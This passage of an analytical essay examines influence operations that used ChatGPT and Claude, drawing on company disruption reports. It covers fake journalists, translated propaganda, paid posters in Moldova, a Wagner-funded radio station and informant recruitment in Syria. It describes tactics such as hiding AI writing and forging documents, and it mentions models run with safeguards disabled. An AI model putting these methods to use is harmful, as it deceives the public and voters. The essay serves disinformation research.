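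There are reasons not to give ChatGPT too much credit, however. Not every article on a well-known site had to get past an editor. One invented author posted on Daily Kos, a progressive American site, in a section where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication. News accounts of the operation list the articles that editors accepted but not the ones they rejected, so readers cannot tell from them how often the polished English worked.

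OpenAI had also closed all the accounts by August 2026, yet an article appeared under one of the invented names in October. It may have been a republished or delayed piece, or the operators may have moved to another model. Either way, the article suggests that the operation could continue for a while without ChatGPT. The operation published only six or seven articles a month, which a couple of competent writers could produce without AI.

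OpenAI seems to have thought that AI gave operators more scale, efficiency, linguistic fluency and editorial ability, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists*. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the company was also struck by how closely the Iranian and Russian operations resembled those of "the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. These views can both be true, because inventing journalists is an old trick that the LLM made available to people whose English was not good enough for it.

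### The same operation's comments

The Iranian operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. The comments cast Washington as the aggressor and Iran as the victim, and questioned whether Israel was a dependable ally, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026). Accounts often posted the comments within minutes of one another.

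Most comments received only a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts. The same was true of more than two dozen waves of hostile Persian replies to Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based in Britain. The operators were apparently writing these replies in their own language, so they had no language barrier to overcome, yet the replies still drew little response.

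In reports to whoever was paying them, the operators measured the success of their comments by the number of views on the posts they commented on, which OpenAI called misleading. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running campaigns for hire but could not identify the firm. Such a firm would have had a reason to make its figures look good, and possibly to favor publishing many articles that a client could see over changing opinions, which is harder to show.

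### Manuel Godsin

Before the Iranian case, OpenAI had found a single invented author who did almost as well in Africa. Articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin" praised Russia, criticised Ukraine and the West, and commented on politics in South Africa and Kenya. OpenAI exposed the ChatGPT user behind the name in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The user mostly wrote requests in English but sometimes pasted in Russian-language instructions from a manager.

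Code for Africa, whose analysts investigate disinformation, then traced the articles. *AI ‘expert’ exposed* (2026), published by the Nigerian newspaper group Vanguard, reports its findings. OpenAI had found Godsin's name on 53 articles, and Code for Africa confirmed 42 of them, which had appeared 77 times on at least 27 websites in eight African countries. Vanguard had itself published at least one of the articles.

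The user tried to hide AI's role in the writing, for example by removing em dashes, which makes the dash an even less reliable clue than it was in 2025. A suspicious editor would probably have done better to check the author's identity than the prose. Godsin claimed a master's degree in international crisis management from the University of Oslo, which told investigators that it offers no such programme and has no record of a student by that name. Godsin's photograph matched one on a Russian legal networking site.

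The outlets could have checked the degree with one email, but many had little interest in doing so. Code for Africa found that investigators had previously flagged 13 of the 27 websites in cases of foreign manipulation and that nine were actively pro-Russian. Of the 77 appearances, 45 were on platforms associated with Independent Media, a large South African group. In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Code for Africa had reported that the same group's titles published articles by another invented journalist, "Jamie Roz", 75 times.

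The Roz persona served the group's own business interests, so it had no foreign-sounding English to disguise. It appeared in the group's titles more often without an LLM than Godsin did with one, and no editor seems to have checked either persona. An operator who can pay for space does not need to win anyone over. Another site, The South African, had labelled its Godsin article as partner content, and it promised afterwards to control paid content more tightly.

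After real outlets published the articles, other sites spread them further. In September 2025, two South African Sunday newspapers and their group's website carried Godsin's claim that the United States was secretly sending aid to Orania, a town that admits only Afrikaners. The Sunday Independent retracted it eight days later. By then, a YouTube channel with almost two million subscribers had made a video of the story, and a large Nigerian forum had picked up the video. Microsoft's news portal, MSN, republished at least nine Godsin articles received from Independent Media.

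The false Orania story, like DCWeekly's Cartier story, probably spread more because of its subject than its style. Godsin's English had to be good enough for a newspaper to print without embarrassment, but it did not have to sound South African, because the supposed author had studied in Norway.

### Real outlets and fake accounts

OpenAI concluded in October 2026 that operations which placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. Its ratings of the operations aimed at English readers fit this conclusion well.

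| Operation | Main way of reaching readers | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs | Fake accounts on X | 1 |
| Nine-emdash Line | Fake accounts on several platforms | 2 |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Fake accounts replying to other people's posts | 2 |
| International Burke Institute | Its own website, accounts and Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Real news outlets | 4 |

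Most of the operations OpenAI has tracked scored one or two, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). The scale itself partly explains this pattern, because fake accounts have to win over real communities to reach category four, while an operation that persuades a few newspapers to print its articles can reach it even if nobody reads them.

The number of actual readers is much less certain. A newspaper's two million followers are only potential readers of an article, and CyberScoop reports that the Iranian stories often drew few comments or reactions. Readers of outlets that specialise in the Middle East may also have already been critical of American policy, much as the Internet Research Agency's tweets mostly reached strong Republicans.

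Still, the gap between the Iranian articles and comments is hard to explain by language, since the same operation used the same model for both and both were presumably fluent. An editor with an established readership had agreed to publish many of the articles, while the comments were posted only by the operation's own accounts.

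## Latin America and Moldova: translated articles, unwitting researchers and paid local posters

Operators in Beijing or Moscow can usually find colleagues who learned English at school, but far fewer who learned Spanish and fewer still who learned Romanian. LLMs should therefore help more with Spanish and Romanian than with English. Governments can also employ people who already write these languages, as Russia does at the Spanish and Moldovan desks of its state news agency, Sputnik.

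Three operations dealt with the cultural competence bottleneck differently. A Chinese operation had ChatGPT translate its articles and got Latin American news sites to publish them. A Russian operation hired Latin Americans who did not know whom they were working for. In Moldova, a Russian-linked network paid residents to post on social media and taught them to use ChatGPT.

### Chinese articles in Peruvian newspapers

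OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes a group of accounts that wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese, mostly during business hours in mainland China. Some of their output was of a familiar kind, short English comments attacking Cai Xia, a dissident who once taught at the Communist Party's Central Party School. Accounts posing as Americans or Indians posted these comments on X and got almost no response.

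The same users also produced long Spanish articles about problems in the United States, including homelessness, fentanyl, political violence and Trump's tariffs. They asked ChatGPT to translate and expand publicly available Chinese-language articles, and Latin American news sites often published the results the same day. The users were especially active before the 2024 summit in Peru of APEC, the Pacific economic forum.

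OpenAI lists 19 of the articles, of which 14 appeared in Peru, two in Mexico, two in Ecuador and one in Spain. The Peruvian outlets were La República, a national daily, the tabloid El Popular, the sports paper Líbero and the women's site Wapa. All four belong to the same publishing group, so a single business arrangement could account for most of the operation's success. Líbero printed an article whose headline means "The absurd stage of masculinity", an unlikely topic for a sports editor to commission.

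At least some of the placements were probably paid for. Wapa labelled one article *patrocinado* ("sponsored"), and one of the users had ChatGPT translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation.

OpenAI did not assess the quality of the Spanish, but the headlines give some idea of it. Their grammar is fine. Five of the 19 capitalise nearly every important word, as English headlines do, whereas Spanish newspapers normally capitalise only the first word and names. Like the em dash, this suggests a chatbot more than a foreign writer. Other headlines have the heavy tone of an official commentary, such as the one about "the impotence and self-limitation" of American sanctions. "Sombras Omnipresentes" ("Omnipresent Shadows") does not indicate what the article is about. A Peruvian subeditor would probably have rewritten several of the headlines.

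The operators translated their articles but hardly localised them. None of the 19 headlines mentions Peru or any other Latin American country. The articles covered an American hotel workers' strike and a hurricane in Florida without explaining why these mattered to readers in Peru.

Like the Iranians' columns, the articles needed little beyond correct language. Nearly all the sites credited the same author, and some linked that person to a Chinese company, Jilin Yousen Culture Communication, so the operators were not maintaining a fake local journalist's persona.

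The LLM may have mattered mainly because it enabled a small company to sell propaganda in Spanish. Chinese state media have long had their own staff to publish in Spanish, but a private contractor in a Chinese province presumably did not. This would fit the 2023 forecast that cheap text would bring in new operators, although OpenAI did not establish who had commissioned the work.

The number of people who read the articles is unknown. OpenAI put the operation in category four of the Breakout Scale because the news sites have many readers, but it could not determine how many of them engaged with the articles. The Iranian articles under invented bylines also reached category four, but their operators had to persuade editors to publish them, so the Spanish case is weaker evidence of the value of good prose.

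### Mia Clark's researchers

In the report that exposed the Iranian journalists, OpenAI also described a Russian operation that it called "Dark Clark". It targeted several Latin American countries, including Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru. It seems to have been meant mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of it concerned domestic politics.

The name comes from Mia Clark, the invented manager of the Social Research Center. The centre presented itself as a research platform on India's relations with Latin America and on people of Indian origin living there. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that the operators used Clark's name to hire, pay and direct researchers. The researchers lived in Latin America and apparently did not know that their employer was Russian. The Internet Research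 Agency had used similar methods in Ghana and at Peace Data.

OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the centre. According to Antoniuk, much of this was original research by employees working in good faith. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI called the centre the most complex front identity it had disrupted in two and a half years.

The arrangement avoided the mistakes that gave away the International Burke Institute, which OpenAI had exposed less than two months earlier. That institute stole its papers and listed dead scholars as experts. Anyone who doubted the Social Research Center could have called a living researcher, who would have vouched for it in good faith.

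Clark's role was also easy to play, because nobody is surprised when the foreign manager of an international research project writes stiff Spanish or knows little about Bolivia. A persona in a neighbourhood group, by contrast, has to sound like a neighbour. The operators left the work that needed local knowledge to people who had it.

The purpose of the research is less clear. An article about the Indian diaspora in Latin America would not obviously turn readers against Ukraine. The operators may have wanted to build a reputation to use later, like the accounts that posted about food for months before Taiwan's elections. They may also have had another client or purpose that OpenAI could not see.

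### A letter to schools in Lima

The operators used ChatGPT for relatively little of the campaign's public writing. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) summarises OpenAI's finding that they mainly used the model to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create material for the campaigns. When it did, they were using the model to translate and edit texts, draft supposedly leaked documents, and write scripts for fake audio recordings.

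Some of these forgeries circulated online, and at least some of the false claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers and officials responded. LLMs are well suited to forging official documents, which are formal and need no jokes or dialect. But a fluent forger can still make the same kind of mistake as the Soviet forgers did with "Dear Joseph". A model can imitate how officials write in general, but it has no information about what two particular officials call each other unless the operator has seen their letters.

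By their own account, the operators emailed schools in Lima in May 2026 from an address that seemed to belong to the regional education directorate. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader of the 1930s and 1940s. Moscow has used Bandera for decades to portray Ukraine as a Nazi country. The operators reported that some schools obeyed and sent back photographs.

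According to Lautman, they then claimed to have placed stories about the events in Peruvian and Polish media. The stories accused Ukraine of spreading extremism in Latin America. Polish readers had a particular reason to be angry, because Bandera's followers massacred Polish villagers during the Second World War. OpenAI confirmed that the articles had appeared.

For the trick to work, the operators had to know which authority gives orders to schools in Lima, how such an order sounds, and which historical grievance would upset people in Poland. An LLM could easily have helped with the first two, and Russian propagandists have long known the third. Julie got the authority wrong when she blamed the council for a hospital closure.

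The head teachers probably cared more about who sent the email than how it was written. Schools often receive dull instructions from officials, and following one about a foreign country's history would not seem strange. The supposed sender of the 1984 Klan letters was much less plausible. Using a suitable institution's name can therefore make up for a good deal of imperfect writing. However, nobody has published the email, so its Spanish may have been excellent.

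### What the operators told their superiors

The claim that schools took part depends on the operators' word, which is not very reliable. OpenAI found that in some of their reports, which they wrote with ChatGPT's help, the operators exaggerated successes or took credit for events they had no part in. Employees who are judged by results have an obvious reason to embellish when their superiors cannot easily check what happened in Peru.

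In one of their claims, the operators said they were behind a false story that President Javier Milei of Argentina, a well-known dog lover, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs, and behind anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. Investigators had previously linked both to Politology, a network that grew out of Yevgeny Prigozhin's operations and has reportedly come under the control of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology, so they may have worked for it, but they may also have been claiming credit for someone else's work. OpenAI could not determine which.

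Whoever invented the collars knew that Milei was cutting public spending in Argentina while talking fondly about his dogs. They may also have been reusing a formula, since DCWeekly's network had accused the Ukrainian president's wife of an extravagant visit to the same jeweller in 2023.

OpenAI placed Dark Clark in category five (amplification by a celebrity or politician), the first operation it had disrupted at that level. This may be partly because a Polish member of the European Parliament had responded to one of the articles about the schools. NPR cites the operators' internal reports for this response, but the articles themselves were real, as were the fact-checks and denials of other false claims, so the rating does not depend entirely on the operators' claims of success.

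Dark Clark had real native writers, but its most visible successes apparently did not come from them, so the high rating should not be attributed to the local researchers. The stories that politicians and fact-checkers reacted to came from forgeries and the letter to the schools, and OpenAI has not reported that the centre's own articles spread.

### Paid by the month in Moldova

Moldova is a former Soviet republic of 2.4 million people between Ukraine and Romania. Most of its people speak Romanian, and many also speak Russian. Russian operators therefore have an advantage similar to the one Chinese operators have in Taiwan, a shared language, but only with part of the audience.

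Before Moldova's parliamentary election of 28 September 2025, a whistleblower sent the BBC a link to a network that organised its work on Telegram. BBC's *How Russian-funded fake news network aims to disrupt election in Europe* describes how a reporter using the name Ana joined. Ana and 34 other recruits attended secret online seminars, including one called "How to go from your kitchen to national leader", and took regular tests. A co-ordinator, Alina Juc, then offered Ana 3,000 Moldovan lei a month (about $170, roughly a fifth of the average Moldovan wage) to produce posts for TikTok and Facebook.

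The trainers taught the recruits to make posts with ChatGPT. They recommended satirical pictures but warned against using too much AI, because the posts had to feel "organic". The first assignments were patriotic posts about figures from Moldovan history. Later the organisers wanted unfounded accusations against President Maia Sandu and the governing pro-European party, PAS, including the claim that Sandu was facilitating child trafficking.

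Russia seems to have paid for the network, while Moldovans helped run it and did the posting. The BBC linked it to Ilan Shor, a Moldovan oligarch who had fled to Moscow, and to Evrazia, an organisation connected to him. Juc's social media profile listed her home as Transnistria, a separatist region of Moldova loyal to Moscow. The BBC filmed her on the phone asking someone to bring money from Moscow for salaries.

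The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), an American group that investigates online manipulation, found that the accounts the BBC had identified belonged to a larger network. Its report *Paid to post* (2025) gives these figures, which are considerably higher than the BBC's.

| | BBC | DFRLab |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | At least 90 on TikTok | 253 on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram |
| Posts | Thousands of videos | 28,708 |
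| Views | More than 23 million | 55.4 million |
| Likes | 860,000 | 2.2 million |
| Period covered | From January 2025 | From autumn 2024 |

The BBC attributes the 55 million views to TikTok alone since January, whereas DFRLab's own count covers three platforms. The larger total works out at about 1,900 views and 77 likes per post. Some of this engagement came from the network itself, because the organisers told recruits to like, share and comment on one another's posts. The roughly 200 recruits could account for many of the likes but only a small share of the views. Some of the audience may also have been in Romania or among Moldovans abroad.

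The average account drew about 220,000 views. The suspected Chinese accounts on Threads before Taiwan's 2026 elections averaged about 250,000, apparently without hundreds of paid residents. The comparison suggests that hiring residents is not the only way to get this many views, but it cannot show that local posters make no difference, because the figures come from different platforms, countries and periods.

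### What the residents added to the posts

Russian-speaking organisers, whom the network called curators, assigned the tasks. Recruits had a daily quota of posts or comments, watched training videos and joined an audio call at eight in the evening. They sent in links to their posts, which the network used to calculate their pay. The curators told them to put each message in their own words but to copy the hashtags exactly.

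Native speakers can easily supply personal wording. A Moldovan knows how a cousin would complain about the government, and can switch between Romanian and Russian as many Moldovans do. The network used both languages heavily. Its Romanian hashtag for a New Year's dance challenge spelled the word for "dancing" as *dansînd*, which many Moldovans grew up with, rather than *dansând*, the standard in Romania. A model trained mostly on text from Romania would probably choose *dansând* unless someone corrected it. But this is a single word, and the curators admitted to deliberately misspelling hashtags to track how far a campaign had spread, so a misspelling in this network could be either a local habit or a tracking device.

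The accounts could sound entirely native, but comparing them could still reveal the co-ordination, as with the Taiwanese dating profiles that all opposed "pan-green". DFRLab compared two TikTok accounts that had published nearly identical content in the same order: the New Year's challenge, a message from Shor, then attacks on the mayor of Chișinău. By late September 2025 the platforms had removed most of the accounts.

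PAS had already been ahead in the polls and won the election with about half the vote. This does not prove the network had no effect, since nobody knows what would have happened without it.

### Whether cost, access or trust explains the hiring

Saving money on writing does not explain why the Moldovan network paid people. If all 200 recruits had received the full rate, the monthly bill would have been 600,000 lei, about $34,000. The network published 12,655 posts from July until late September, so each would have cost at most about eight dollars. Low wages made the residents affordable, but ChatGPT could have drafted the text for a tiny fraction of the cost.

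The need for physical access better explains why the operation paid locals. Juc also offered Ana 200 lei an hour in cash to interview people in Chișinău about how they would vote, and to secretly record supporters of the pro-Russian opposition. Juc said this was to "prevent the vote from being rigged", which suggests that the organisers wanted material for disputing a PAS victory. Fifteen hours of this work paid as much as a month of posting. ChatGPT can write a questionnaire, but the street interviews and secret recordings required someone in the city.

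The Moldovan news site NordNews sent its own undercover participant into another part of the Evrazia programme for five months. Its editor, Iulianna Volkova, described the training at a conference reported by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). The trainers included lecturers from Russian state universities, and some participants were only 16. The lessons covered polling, manipulating opinion, a scheme for organised mass voting, and how to buy vodka, hand it out and show people how to vote. An organisation that already pays people for such work may ask them to post as well.

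The Moldovan police chief told the BBC that Shor's campaign centred on money in 2024 and moved to disinformation in 2025. The campaign may have partly combined the two, since a person who receives 3,000 lei a month from one side of an election has a reason to vote for it, whatever the posts achieve. Politology also seems to have made a habit of hiring people. Lautman cites an investigation by the journalists' group Forbidden Stories that identified more than 60 Russian operatives who recruited journalists, paid local outlets and worked with political figures in Africa and Latin America. Operators who have recruited people for years may go on doing so after the original reason has weakened.

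Trust explains the recruitment of priests better than the hiring of people to post online. The Moldovan accounts were mostly new and anonymous, and some posed as news outlets, so viewers had no personal reason to believe them. EDMO's *Republic of Moldava two days before the elections* (2025), from a European network of disinformation researchers, reports that Russian-backed networks recruited Orthodox priests through pilgrimages to Moscow and had them spread messages against the EU on Telegram. Parishioners have known their priest for years, and a model can't create that history for an account.

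Even a trusted messenger needs listeners who are inclined to agree. *The Last Mile of Russian Interference*, published by the French military research institute IRSEM, draws on fieldwork in summer 2025 in Gagauzia, an autonomous region in southern Moldova. The researchers found that the spread of pro-Russian stories did not fully explain their success there. People were also responding to real or perceived marginalisation by the rest of the country. A fluent outsider can learn about such a grievance and repeat it, as the Chinese operators did with American electricity bills, but the grievance existed before the operation.

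Residents can also do the reviewing assumed in the 2023 cost calculation. Each Moldovan recruit could read ChatGPT's draft as a native and fix whatever sounded wrong. Sponsored Discontent's Chinese users apparently had no such reader, and their odd headlines were published uncorrected. Neither the BBC nor DFRLab says the curators hired people for this reason, but the benefit would exist even if unplanned.

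Recruits can also expose an operation. The BBC and NordNews both got inside the Moldovan network because it was constantly recruiting. Sponsored Discontent gave reporters no such opening, but its use of ChatGPT exposed the connection between its tweets about Cai Xia and its articles in Latin American newspapers. Ben Nimmo, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools*, said that investigators could not otherwise have linked the two.

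## Operations built with Claude: foreign-run and native-run campaigns compared

The Russian operators in Latin America and the organisers in Moldova got their knowledge of local culture by hiring people who had it, so their cases can't show how well a foreigner with an LLM does alone. Comparing foreign-run and native-run operations that used the same tool would be more useful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) allows such a comparison. It describes nine influence operations that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of the operators were writing for audiences in a foreign country, and others for audiences in their own.

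If native-run campaigns still do better, some of the foreign operators' handicap remains. If the two do equally well, Claude may have removed the handicap, or the handicap may never have mattered much.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic can see operators preparing an operation, but not what happens to their material after they publish it. It therefore searched public platforms for the material, drew on other companies' data and public reporting, and rated all but one of the operations on the Breakout Scale. It also has the same commercial interest in its findings as OpenAI does.

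| Operator | Run by | Audience | Shared language | Channel | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian co-ordinator in Bangui | Foreigner, with a local station's staff | Central African Republic | No | FM radio, Telegram, local news outlets | 4 |
| Three Iranian state institutions | Natives in Iran, foreigners elsewhere | Iran and other countries | Only in Iran | Iranian messaging apps, foreign platforms | 3 |
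| User linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Foreigner | Sudan, Europe, the United Nations | With Sudan | About 300 influencer accounts, a front organisation | 3 |
| French advertising agency | Foreigners, except in France | United States, Brazil, France, DR Congo and others | With France and DR Congo | About 70 fake news sites, more than 300 X accounts | 2 |
| Istanbul technology company | Foreigners | Malaysia | No | About 1,000 fake X accounts, a fake news site | 2 |
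| Four people working for Russian state media | Mostly foreigners | Moldova, Latin America, Africa, worldwide | In part | Sputnik, RIA Novosti, RT | None given |
| Exiled Iranian opposition group | Exiles | Iranians at home and abroad | Yes | Its own television, radio and social media | 2 |
| One person in Bangladesh | Native | Rural Bangladesh | Yes | Videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | 3 |
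| One person, probably in Kenya | Native | Kenya | Yes | Fake accounts on X | 1 |

### A radio station in Bangui

The highest-rated operation targeted the Central African Republic, where mercenaries from Russia's Wagner Group have long supported the government. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, produced daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a local FM station. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. The speaker gave Claude a topic and pro-Russian, anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, posts and graphics. Anthropic thought most of the results looked like the work of an ordinary Central African journalist.

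Of the report's foreign-run cases, this one best supports the idea that an LLM can stand in for local cultural knowledge. But the support is limited, because Anthropic's investigators made the judgement and Central African listeners might have disagreed. News scripts are also a weak test of cultural knowledge, since they need no jokes or dialect.

The Bangui station also had its own staff, most of them presumably Central Africans. The operator used Claude to draft employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". Claude also helped score the employees' articles and recommend whom to keep or dismiss. In Moldova, by contrast, residents could correct what ChatGPT had written.

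Radio Lengo Songo had built up its listeners over years, so its audience did not depend on good prose either. A presenter could translate a French script into Sango, a low-resource language that models handle less well. The operator also got material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian state media group's training programme for foreign journalists in exchange for airtime. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, the network that the Russians behind Dark Clark repeatedly asked ChatGPT about.

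### Fake news sites for hire

Two of the foreign-run operations were commercial. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* described a forerunner in April 2025. An operator selling influence to clients in several countries used Claude to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote their comments in the appropriate languages and decided whether a persona should like, share, answer or ignore a post. The clients' interests were European, Iranian, Kenyan and Emirati, according to Abidi's *Anthropic’s Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas*, and the personas had instructions to answer with humour or sarcasm when somebody called them bots.

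A persona that can make a decent joke about being a bot shows more cultural competence than the Telegram accounts that took the Grinch video seriously, but Anthropic did not publish the jokes or people's reactions to them. It reported that the personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, which may mean only that they commented on those accounts' posts. Nothing they wrote went viral, but the operator apparently wanted to promote moderate opinions over a long period instead, and the Breakout Scale measures that kind of success poorly.

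The French agency LKM Company aimed for volume. It registered web addresses for about 70 invented local news sites within ten weeks in mid-2025, gave each site a matching X account, and added more than 250 accounts to comment on the articles. Claude wrote or rewrote at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site. The agency had the same story rewritten with opposite slants for different readers and added politics to stories that had none. Anthropic thinks the agency took whichever side a client paid for.

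A single operation in 20 languages could test the value of shared culture. The agency's staff were presumably natives of France. They shared a language with educated readers in the Democratic Republic of Congo, but neither language nor nationality with Americans or Brazilians. If local culture had made a large difference, the French sites should have stood out.

Anthropic did not compare engagement by language, but it found little engagement with most of the articles it identified. The Congolese page got the most shares in the early weeks. This is weak evidence about the quality of its French, because most of the accounts following the network at that time were fake personas connected with Congo. At least one client probably also had an interest in Congo's conflict with Rwanda.

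The Istanbul company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, tried to make up for its distance from Malaysia with data. It used Claude to build a platform that combined census figures, election results and millions of voter records, and sorted voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and royalty, the country's most sensitive subjects. An operator can get some local knowledge from such data, such as which constituencies are mostly Malay and Muslim, but can't learn from a census what people there find funny about their member of parliament.

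Much of what the company sold required no cultural knowledge. Customers could choose how many artificial views a politician's posts got, and someone requested a million for the Malaysian prime minister's account. The company also ran a fake news site, *Malaysia Pulse*, and used Claude to rewrite real Malaysian news reports several times. The local detail in those articles came from Malaysian journalists, as DCWeekly's American detail had come from Fox News. The site also carried articles from Russian and Chinese state media without attribution. Anthropic found no sign that real Malaysians had shared any of it.

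### Staff of Russian and Iranian state institutions

The four people working for Russian state media needed Claude's cultural knowledge least. One was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who must have known Moldovan politics well. This person had Claude turn Romanian-language news, polls and opposition politicians' posts into Russian articles for Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti. Other outlets then repeated the stories, which made them appear independently confirmed. Some of the stories that ran before the 2025 election were fabrications about President Sandu.

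One of the Telegram posts had about 2,000 views, similar to the average post by Moldova's paid residents. A single post is weak evidence, but the similarity doesn't support the idea that a state outlet with professional editors attracts views more easily.

Another of the four, a contractor, wrote articles in "Latin American Spanish" for Sputnik's Spanish service and for a Telegram channel that posed as independent local commentary. Nobody grows up speaking Latin American Spanish, since words for things like an electricity bill differ between countries, but this matters little in commentary on world affairs. A presenter and producer at Sputnik's Spanish service oversaw the work, so it had an editor who knew the language.

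A third person had Claude write captions, headlines and voice-over scripts for RT's English-language newsroom, and Anthropic confirmed that at least one of these went on air. RT has long been able to hire people who write English, so Claude's contribution here was speed.

The Iranian case looks more like a test of languages, because the three institutions worked in Persian, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English and planned to expand to 20 languages. One of them, the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, wanted its cultural attachés abroad to direct stories that would appear to come from foreigners. During the 2026 war, another of the three attributed false claims to American research institutions, including RAND and Brookings.

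Anthropic rated the Iranian operations a three, but the spread it documented was mostly inside Iran. Its main evidence was that channels sympathetic to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, had carried the material on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging app whose users mostly read Persian. The institutions were native to that audience, and they also paid to promote their content. The rating is therefore not evidence that Claude's Malay or Spanish persuaded anyone to share anything.

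Much of their work with Claude was administrative, including doctrine manuals, plans for ministries, lists of people to target and arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Anthropic thinks this work would otherwise have taken an office full of staff. Claude was making up for a shortage of labour, which native-run operations also face.

### Two native operators

A person in Gaibandha, a rural district in northern Bangladesh, used Claude to invent news in favour of the Awami League, the party that lost power after the uprising of 2024. A program asked for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 descriptions of pictures. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which is about 100 batches. Other software turned the text into video, and the operator could schedule the videos a month ahead. (It helps that invented news does not go out of date.)

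The operator knew the audience and wanted stories that were "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers, many of whom could not read well and would be listening to a livestream. A foreigner might not have thought of that, and might have published long articles in elegant Bengali. But a model can write simply for anyone who asks, so the operator's advantage was knowing what to ask for.

Videos matching the material appeared on several channels across all three platforms, and Anthropic rated the operation a three. But it found no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond those channels, which would make the operation a two on Nimmo's definition, so the rating may be too high. It is unclear whether the channels belonged to the operator or to people who had picked up the videos.

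The Kenyan operator did worse than any foreigner in the table. The operator had Claude write sets of exactly 50 X posts meant to look like spontaneous opinions. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator used the same template to advertise shops.

Chinese operators had failed to interest Americans in complaints about American electricity bills. A Kenyan operator, by contrast, had experience of Kenyan bills, knew how Kenyans talk online, and had local influencers who could post the material. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the posts never spread beyond the fake accounts and influencers on one platform. One possible reason is that 50 posts praising an energy minister would interest few people in any country.

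The Kenyan also used Claude to make drafts sound more human, and the Russian speaker in Bangui wanted the signs of machine writing removed as well. Both operators, native and foreign, worried about sounding like a chatbot. A foreign operator's use of an LLM is not in itself evidence of a cultural handicap, because people without one, like the Kenyan, also want text that takes little effort to produce.

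### Why the ratings are weak evidence

The ratings follow the distribution channel more closely than the operator's origin. The operation with a radio station was rated highest, and a native-run operation that had only fake accounts on X was rated lowest. Anthropic concluded that most of the material it found drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest genuine reach came through state media, on radio and global television. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about stories in established news outlets.

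Nine operations are too few to say much more. If the Iranian institutions count as foreign and the exiles are left out, five rated operations were foreign-run and two were native-run. There are

$$\binom{7}{2} = 21$$

ways to choose two operations out of seven. So even if the two native-run operations had outranked all the others, there would have been about a one in 21 chance of getting that result by luck. In fact one ranked near the top and the other ranked last.

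The operations also differed in much more than culture. Radio Lengo Songo had been on air since 2017, while *Malaysia Pulse* got its web address in May 2026, at most a few months before Anthropic banned the account behind it. Anthropic says it disrupted the French network before it could build an audience, but the network's sites had been up since the summer of 2025, so they must have had several months to attract readers.

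Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and it warns that they are not typical. An unremarkable foreign campaign that failed because of its odd Malay might not have made the list. The company also could not see operators who use other models. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reports that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used freely available Chinese models, mostly with the safeguards switched off, to run hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. American officials and researchers called these campaigns crude.

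Operators also move between AI companies. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator after a tip from OpenAI about someone who had returned after a ban. A ban by one company may therefore not end an operation, and a rating may cover only part of the period it was active.

Finally, Anthropic rated operations that had used its own model, and it applied the scale unevenly. It gave the Malaysian platform a two for material that appeared on several platforms with no breakout, but gave the Emirati operation a three largely for running on several platforms. An outside reviewer might have swapped the two ratings. The general finding of low engagement is more trustworthy than any single rating because Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found much the same at Graphika, which does not sell a language model.

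### Conversations in Syrian Arabic and Persian

Anthropic's section on surveillance offers better evidence about language. A user who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic spent several days trying to recruit informants in Syria who might have access to the new Syrian army's units of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from north-western China. Anthropic believes the user's aims matched those of Chinese state security and, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor.

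Claude helped plan the approach, wrote messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. The user also had it play an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the messages for dialect, military terms and their likely effect on the reader. The user offered money in return for reports on the units.

Holding a conversation is a harder test than writing an article, because it requires understanding what the other person has just said, including hints and jokes, and answering in time. Julie, the imaginary nurse, failed at this when her neighbour joked about the car park. The fraudsters in Anthropic's 2025 report, who posed as hiring managers, needed less from Claude because they wrote poor English themselves and had Claude rewrite it as a native speaker would. The recruiter in Syria could not have written or read any of the messages.

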